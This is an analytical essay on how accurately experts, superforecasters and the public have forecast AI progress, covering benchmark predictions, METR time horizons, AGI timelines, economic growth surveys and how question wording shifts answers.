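The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions about AI every month. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast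 is therefore certain to be too low, and AI reached the 2030 figure years early.

The gap looks smaller in terms of problems solved. A reader of the institute's post points out that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. An expert who predicted 14% was expecting about two correct answers. With so few problems, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Because the question counts the best score of any model, one lucky run can also determine the result.

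In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median. The other two medians will also be too low if any model's horizon exceeds that of Mythos by more than about 13% before the year ends.

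The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated, whereas doubling every four months would have taken it to about 6.4 hours. The median forecast is therefore roughly what someone would get by compounding correctly at the older, slower rate. The experts' error looks more like slow updating than exponential growth bias, although we can't tell from a median how any individual expert arrived at her forecast.

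### Milestones that came early and milestones that didn't come

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded their median forecasts as of June 2023. He found that AI had reached six milestones earlier than forecast and had missed the forecast dates for another six. He concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias in either direction.

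That balance depends on when he did the grading. The six milestones that came early all had a forecast date of 2026, and in 2023 such a forecast could count as wrong only if it was too slow. Another 15 milestones were neither due nor reached. The remaining 11 had forecast dates up to 2023. AI had reached five of them within about a year of the forecast date and had not reached the other six. Someone who graded only those 11 would have called the researchers too optimistic about AI.

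This problem is worse for the follow-up survey, which Grace's team ran in summer 2022. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than its respondents expected and none came later. But the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023.

Even so, the forecasts were poor. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect only about three surprises of that size among 32 milestones. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey began. For instance, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. Like the laypeople in Meikle's first study, many researchers had not kept up with what AI could already do. ChatGPT then reached another five milestones, more than half of the nine, three months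 after the survey ended. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. A researcher who always says that a moderately difficult task is six years away would have said 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about halfway between staying the same and moving the full six years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because AI happened to be able to do such tasks after about the number of years that researchers habitually name.

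The forecasts also erred in different directions for different types of task. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI advanced faster than the 2016 forecasts predicted in language and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. One overdue milestone was folding laundry, which people find easy, and Dreyfuss and Raux's work on human projection would suggest this kind of error.

The wording of a question can affect whether a forecast is too early or too late. In the 2016 survey, researchers who named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images said 2020. Those who gave the probability that it would be able to do so by 2026 also said 50%. If AI gained this ability in 2021, the first forecast was too early and the second too late.

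### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, as were failed predictions and those whose dates had not yet passed.

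Failed predictions like Simon's are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that people generally expect AI too soon, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found 19 surveys on the subject, going back to 1972. All the combined forecasts were for dates after 2030, so events can't yet have shown that any of them were too early or too late.

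Some people have also recently predicted faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several such predictions for that year. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which the page rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, and the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet on AGI by the end of the year. A few people's public statements are weak evidence of what most people believe, but they show that not everyone finds rapid progress hard to believe.

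The most detailed fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after 49 months, in spring 2029.

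That would still be rapid. Someone who expected the same event in 2045 would have been wrong by far more than *AI 2027*, and in the opposite direction. A forecast can therefore be too fast and still be more accurate than a moderate one.

Individual predictions came closer than the 65% figure suggests. *Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)* compares the scenario's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 with the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored by the end of September. The comparison depends on which test runs count, since the AI Digest survey gave a lower figure, 80.9%, as the best score for all of 2025.

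A bigger error was overestimating how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that it made this estimate before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, it thought the speed-up had only just reached the level it had assumed for the start of the year. The Hypermind forecasters had made the opposite error, starting from too low a value.

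The moderate forecast for self-driving cars looks more accurate so far. The AI researcher Stuart Russell expected them to account for 90% of the miles driven in the United States by some time between 2025 and 2030, while laypeople gave a median of 2055. Neither forecast has resolved, but people still drive nearly all of those miles in late 2026. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so 90% would be hard to reach by 2030 even if every new car could drive itself from tomorrow. The laypeople's later date may reflect pessimism about the technology or just knowledge of how long people keep their cars.

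### Test scores and real-world use

The example of cars suggests that people underestimate what AI can do in tests and overestimate how soon it will change anything else. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found some support for this. The forecasts showed no overall bias on the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved. But Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the share prices of technology companies, though this could be chance.

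Prieto doubts that these other measures are very informative about AI. Some questions concerned a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others concerned the number of papers published over about six months, a period in which the timing of conferences affects the count more than the growth of the field does. Most of the questions also resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs that users expected more progress than occurred.

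The AI Digest survey tested the rule on newer questions. In it, 421 people, mostly readers of the website's newsletter or followers of its X account, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, respondents predicted 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research and sets the score of human experts at 1, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%.

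The respondents' largest error was on a real-world measure, revenue, which they underestimated. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained the true figure.

Part of this error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given a forecast of about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8 times, faster than the median respondent expected, even though half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people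 by 2030.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating concern about technology. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI compares this to the way technologists tend to exaggerate the importance of their own technology.

So the simple rule fails for revenue. Different measures of real-world use depend on different changes, some much slower than others. A company can buy access to a new model the day it comes out, which raises revenue at once. Replacing the nation's cars takes decades, and a programmer with a more capable tool may still spend most of her day reviewing its work. High revenue also doesn't prove that customers are getting much done with AI, since many are still experimenting. It is consistent to expect fast progress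 on benchmarks and slow change in most workplaces, and the record gives some support to both expectations.

### How the choice of forecasters affects the record

The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks than the XPT superforecasters, but they were an unusual group. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. People who worry about AI and follow it closely are the least likely to resist the idea that it is improving fast. The respondents also had an easier task, because they forecast one year ahead instead of two or three, and by 2025 everyone had seen earlier forecasts fail. We can't tell which of these differences made them more accurate.

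The forecasters did not update too slowly either. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Forecasts made before this result was announced were too low, and those made afterward were slightly too high.

Surveys of researchers may miss the people who know most. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published conference papers, and 20% replied. Those who replied had less influential publication records than those who didn't and were more likely to work at universities. Company researchers, who see new models before the public does, were less likely to take part. Secrecy rules can also keep well-informed people out of forecasts. The participant who commented on Steinhardt's post also took part in the XPT, and was one of the few people who knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before its release. He withdrew from the MMLU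 question to avoid using the information.

Writing forecasts down also seems to make them more accurate. In 2022, Steinhardt believed experts were even worse than Hypermind users at predicting benchmarks. A year later, he ranked the XPT's experts above both its superforecasters and Hypermind. He suggests that experts who register a forecast may be better than average, and that they think harder about a formal prediction than about a casual remark. Much of the evidence that ChatGPT astonished experts consists of casual remarks, often made afterwards.

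The opposite problem arises when people become famous because they were right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely correct, apart from details such as the date of American restrictions on chip exports and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. But if 200 people had each written a scenario with a 1% chance of matching events this well, we would expect about two to succeed, and we would read those two today. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement, because readers knew about it before anyone could check it. It predicted faster progress than occurred, though not by a wide margin.

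Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of who is right about the long term. In the XPT, participants who did better on the resolved questions held much the same views on long-term risks as those who did worse. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks very slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, a difference that chance could easily explain.

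## What experts and the public expect when asked

Nobody can score most forecasts for 2030 or 2050 yet, but surveys can show whether people expect moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

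### Three scenarios for 2030

In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios in a separate survey. This table gives some of their content:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
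| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take a person 5 days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | They load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory in the world |

In the rapid scenario, AI can also write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. Respondents who expected fast progress in software but slow progress in robots had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall.

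The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and 28% to choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. In Karger and colleagues' survey, superforecasters put more weight on the slow scenario (45.0%) than on the moderate one (42.4%), and members of the public were split almost evenly between the two (40.8% and 41.0%). The compromise effect could explain why the experts favoured the middle option, but a strong general preference for middle options should have shown up in the other two groups too. The experts may simply have found the moderate scenario the most likely.

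### The dispute over the 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, argued that nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from their answers.

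Two experts could both answer 23% but have different forecasts. One might be certain that progress will end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise none will. The first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

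The post makes the same point with a volcano. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that it will erupt by 2050, and we ask her what percentage of volcanologists will then say that it has erupted. Volcanologists will all agree, so the actual percentage will be close to 0% or 100%. If she gives the more likely figure, she says 100%, although she thinks an eruption is only slightly more likely than not. If she averages over the two possibilities, she says 51%. The panel's question doesn't specify whether respondents should give the more likely figure or the average.

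One of the institute's researchers replied that the format makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts, because the panel's vote can serve as the verdict when no measurement will settle whether 2030 looks more like the moderate scenario or the rapid one. He also defended reading the answers as probabilities that a scenario would be the best match. The institute nevertheless revised its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

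The answers still put a limit on how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, provided that they averaged over the possibilities. If an expert gives a probability *p* that at least half of the panel will choose "rapid", the share she expects must be at least half of *p*. An answer of 23% therefore means that

$$p \le \frac{0.23}{0.5} = 0.46$$

So the average expert gave at most a 46% chance, and possibly a much lower one, that half or more of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The panel therefore wasn't confident of rapid progress, but we can't tell whether the experts thought it fairly likely or very unlikely.

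Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match. On average, economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate and 14.0% to the rapid.

The forum post also objects that even the slow scenario describes very capable AI. In that scenario, AI can match a competent assistant on any well-defined household errand that can be done on a computer in an hour or less, and can make a song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label. The post calls this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Someone who expects AI to stop improving has no better option than "slow".

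But the institute's report described the same scenario as a plateau close to current levels, and its researcher says some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Both descriptions have some support, because the scenario combines abilities that are developing at different speeds. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so on METR's tests AI could already do about half of the eight-hour software tasks, although real freelance jobs are messier. Household robots are further off. According to the forum post, Metaculus users did not expect robots that could do such chores until mid-2032, about a year and a half after the date in the "slow" scenario.

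If the list of options influenced the panel, it probably led them to forecast faster progress. The list starts with a considerable advance, which implies that this is the minimum to expect, and it has no separate option for stagnation that could have taken some of the probability. A list running from stagnation through moderate progress to superhuman AI might have produced lower probabilities for everything beyond the slow scenario. The researcher said the institute was testing the effects of framing within the panel.

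### When the panel expects AGI

In April and May 2026, the panel answered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour. Participants gave the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this agreement if it happens.

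The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are late partly because the definition is strict. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was no better than an average architect would not qualify. Neither would one that met the standard in every field but cost ten times as much as a person. The date also refers to when panelists agree that a system qualifies, which could be years after the first such system appears if they argue about it. An expert could therefore expect AI to do most office work by 2035 and still answer 2050.

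The institute doesn't report an earlier AGI date for comparison, but the panel has answered one other long-term question twice. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, participants predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

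| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Few people changed their minds by much. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. Many of the experts who moved seem to have converged on level 8. The share who thought it was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, while the probability of level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%.

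This could be slow updating, since AI's measured abilities improved a great deal in those nine months. But it could also be reasonable, because an expert who already expected fast progress in 2025 learned little when it came, and AI's importance in 2040 depends on laws, costs and habits as well as on its abilities.

The superforecasters' change is more informative, because we would not expect a group with a lasting aversion to fast progress to move the most. In the 2022 tournament, their forecasts of AI benchmarks were less accurate than the experts', and in the panel's first surveys they still expected slightly less progress overall. By spring 2026 they had moved about twice as far as the experts on Silver's scale and gave a slightly earlier date for AGI.

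### Capable AI and ordinary growth

Someone can believe that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks but doubt that the economy will change much. To separate the two judgements, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario. They surveyed 69 academic economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

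The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly economic growth. The researchers combined company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
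| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall growth forecast of about 2.5% is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, although the average economist gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the forecasts rise only to around 4%, about as fast as the American economy grew from 1951 to 1973. Some economists have discussed growth of 30% a year if AI can replace human labour, but no group's median forecast was close to that.

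Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% shortens the time the economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. Karger and colleagues calculate that by 2050 the country would be 25% richer under the economists' rapid scenario than under their overall forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% in the rapid scenario, with AI responsible for roughly 10 million lost jobs. These effects are large, but far smaller than the transformation that some leaders of AI companies predict.

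The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. An economist could give all of these reasons without doubting what AI will be able to do.

The economists' low growth figures differ in two ways from the results of Meikle, who says his participants accepted a premise and then refused its unwelcome implications. His participants rated the result of a multiplication, whereas the step from capable AI to fast growth depends on how firms, workers and governments respond. Most people would also welcome high growth, so a dislike of it can't explain the low figures. Anchoring might explain them, since Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey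 displayed historical data prominently and that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

They also broke down the total variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from different views about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from different views about how likely rapid progress is. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become.

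A rough calculation shows why views on AI mattered so little. Suppose that growth is 3.3% if progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20%. Their growth forecasts are then

$$2.3 + 0.067 \times 1.0 \approx 2.37 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.3 + 0.20 \times 1.0 = 2.50$$

They differ by only 0.13 percentage points, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points. So most of the disagreement is about the consequences of rapid progress, and this is because the economists expect those consequences to be modest. If they all thought that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference in probability would put their forecasts 3.7 points apart, and views about AI's abilities would matter a great deal.

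The analysis also understates disagreement about AI because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Economists at the lower quartile gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17%, and those at the upper quartile gave it 60%. The analysis counts any effect of that difference on their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy.

Later surveys suggest that people expect rapid AI progress to affect some outcomes much more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in June and July 2026, LEAP's median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years if progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. But no group's median forecast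 for the world's average life satisfaction, now 5.44 out of 10, exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. The forecasters noted that even the financial crisis and the pandemic had barely changed this average.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The panel's scenarios describe how far AI will get by 2030, but not whether progress will accelerate along the way. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration directly. They surveyed eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, so the results give only a rough indication.

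The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For instance, if it had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year.

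The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then had to suppose that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. So the superforecasters would consider acceleration much more likely given strong evidence of AI's research ability. Their lower starting figure seems to reflect doubt that AI would reach that point in time.

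The two groups did not agree on the consequences. The study asked about several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, or the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times faster, but a gap remained. Most experts assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether such an acceleration would mean AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

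As in the economists' survey, people who agreed about AI's abilities still disagreed greatly about what those abilities would lead to. The gap between the two groups remained even when both were asked to assume that fast progress had happened, so disbelief in fast progress does not explain the superforecasters' low figures.

### Where the public is slower and where it is faster

Members of the public on the LEAP panel generally expect less AI progress than experts do. In the first three surveys, they predicted less progress in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not expect systematically more or less progress than those who had forecast poorly.

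| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI is at least as important as the printing press | 32% | 22% |
| Year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2037 |
| Chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 62% | 35% |

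The last figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports an even higher median for superforecasters, 70%.

How the public's expectations compare with experts' depends on which experts we choose. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected people to use generative AI in about 10% of work hours in 2030, the same as the panel's public. The public in that survey gave the rapid scenario an 18.1% chance, higher than the economists (14.0%) or the superforecasters (12.6%). They also expected faster growth by mid-century than the economists did, whether or not AI progress is rapid.

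Surveys that ask about human-level AI in general terms find much shorter timelines among the public. In AIMS, the 2023 American survey described earlier, the median guesses would have put human-level AI in 2028 and AGI in 2025, a quarter of a century before the panel's median expert did. Laypeople in Meikle's study also expected human-level AI slightly earlier than the experts had.

The contrast may arise partly because the AIMS respondents had a different kind of AGI in mind from the panel's. They probably took the term to mean something less than AI that matches people across most cognitive work, since AI that capable can't arrive three years before human-level AI. The AIMS medians are also earlier because they leave out respondents who said "never". If a third of all respondents had said "never", for example, the median for the whole sample would be the date by which three-quarters of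 the others expected AGI.

The starting figures may also matter. The panel told its members that people used generative AI in about 2% of work hours, which may have made 10% seem like a bold forecast. A question about human-level AI includes no such figure, so respondents can give whatever date they have picked up from films and headlines. If this is right, people expect vague, impressive advances soon but slow change in anything they can count, and they have never compared the two expectations.

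Motivated reasoning doesn't fit the pattern well. The public likes AI less than the experts do. In spring 2026, 42% of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. If dislike made people expect less progress, that could explain the public's low figures on the panel, but not why the public gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the superforecasters did, or why respondents to the AIMS survey gave such early dates for AGI.

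A comparison among the experts also counts against the idea that personal stakes shape forecasts. Employees of AI companies have much to gain from rapid progress, and many economists have built careers on studying slow-moving institutions. Yet Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's types of expert, few of them statistically significant. These stakes had no visible effect on the forecasts, though people who agree to a monthly forecasting survey may be unusually willing to set their interests aside.

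In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that the public and superforecasters had underestimated it more than experts had.

### Dates, probabilities and amounts

The form of a question can change the answer as much as the choice of respondents. The panel's AGI forecast is an example. The median expert gave the year 2050, which sounds as if experts expect AGI by then. But that date assumes that panelists agree on AGI before 2100, which has only an 80% chance. The probability of agreement by 2050 is therefore about

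$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%, which sounds as if experts doubt it. To reach 50%, we have to go on to about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate, because the two figures may come from different experts.) A reporter who asked for a date and one who asked for a probability could write opposite headlines about the same beliefs.

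In that case the beliefs are consistent and only sound different, but often they are inconsistent. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, asking for a date instead of a probability moved the forecast for image classification from 2026 to 2020. People who name a date may imagine that the event happens and then consider how long it would take, without considering that it may not happen, as they would have to when giving a probability.

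Changing what the question asks about can affect the answers even more. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047. According to the forum post on the LEAP survey, another version of the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, and the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Since occupations consist of tasks, an AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. The institute's researcher replied that people can reasonably dispute this, but few would argue that it justifies a 69-year difference.

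Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. The post also describes a 2023 survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they gave odds and saw examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. If a survey reports a 5% or 10% chance of some extreme AI scenario, much of that figure may be due to the percentage scale.

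The panel's forecasts of time horizons also let us compare answers to "how much" and "when" questions. In spring 2026, all three groups predicted the longest 80% time horizon of the year and when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours or more. From each group's prediction for 2026 and the starting point of 1.5 hours, we can calculate when the horizon would reach eight hours if it kept doubling at the same rate, and when it would if it gained only the same number of hours each month.

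| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours, if doubling continues | Eight hours, if growth is linear | Eight hours, the group's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a straight-line extrapolation, as if they had not accounted for compounding. The experts and the public gave dates even later than a straight line implies. For the public's two answers to be consistent, the horizon would have to double in about eight months and then take roughly a decade to grow from three hours to eight.

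Relative to the trend, these are the slowest forecasts in any of the surveys. Exponential growth bias alone can't explain them, because even its most extreme form produces a straight line. The bias would also be surprising here, because Schonger and Sele's students, who knew the doubling time, were accurate when asked for a date. Unlike those students, the panel had no guarantee that growth would continue, and some members may have expected a sharp slowdown. Others may have taken "eight hours or more" to include tasks of several days, which would be harder than reaching a horizon of exactly eight hours. A well-informed forecaster could also have given a late date because METR has so few long tasks that it might be unable to confirm an eight-hour horizon when a model reaches one. That is unlikely to have influenced many members of the public, who may just have felt that 2037 was a reasonable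 number of years away.

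## How the charge of bias is used in arguments about AI timelines

In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared people who doubt rapid AI progress with those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020. The public's forecast that AI won't reliably do eight-hour software tasks until 2037 looks like the mistake he described.

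### The comparison with Covid-19

Schrittwieser's argument goes roughly like this:

1. In early 2020, anyone who extended the curve of Covid-19 cases could see a pandemic coming, but most politicians and journalists still treated it as a remote possibility.
2. People now make the same mistake about AI. They see it make errors and conclude that it will never do the work well, or they notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped.
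3. Measurements show steady exponential growth instead. METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months, and the newest models were on or above the trend.
4. The growth isn't confined to software. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of work tasks from 44 occupations, and experts who didn't know who had done the work rated the best model's almost as highly as that of experienced professionals.
5. It would be very surprising if such consistent growth suddenly stopped. AI should therefore be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and match experts in many industries by the end of that year.

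The comparison holds for people who judge a growing quantity by its present size. If a town has 50 cases and the number doubles every three days, it will have about 50,000 a month later. A mayor who relaxes because there are only 50 cases makes the same mistake as a manager who sees AI fail at a two-day project and concludes that it will never complete one. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, adds that people who avoid imagining exponential growth may also avoid remembering that they failed to imagine it, and he recommends writing predictions down.

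Schrittwieser wrote down his predictions, and the one about AI working an eight-hour day did well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. But at 80% success, the record in May was still only about three hours, and he had not said which success rate he meant.

The comparison with Covid-19 is weaker for predicting how long growth will last. Epidemiologists knew that cases were rising because each infected person infected several others and nearly everyone was still susceptible. Nobody understands AI progress that well. Even Covid-19 cases soon stopped growing at their early rate, partly because people stayed at home. If a thousand cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the world's population after 69 days. It was therefore a mistake either to dismiss the early figures or to extend them for ten weeks.

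So the argument also needs the premise that whatever drives the growth of AI will last as long as the forecast does. Schrittwieser supports this premise with the consistency of the trend. That is real evidence, but the trend would look just as consistent shortly before a slowdown.

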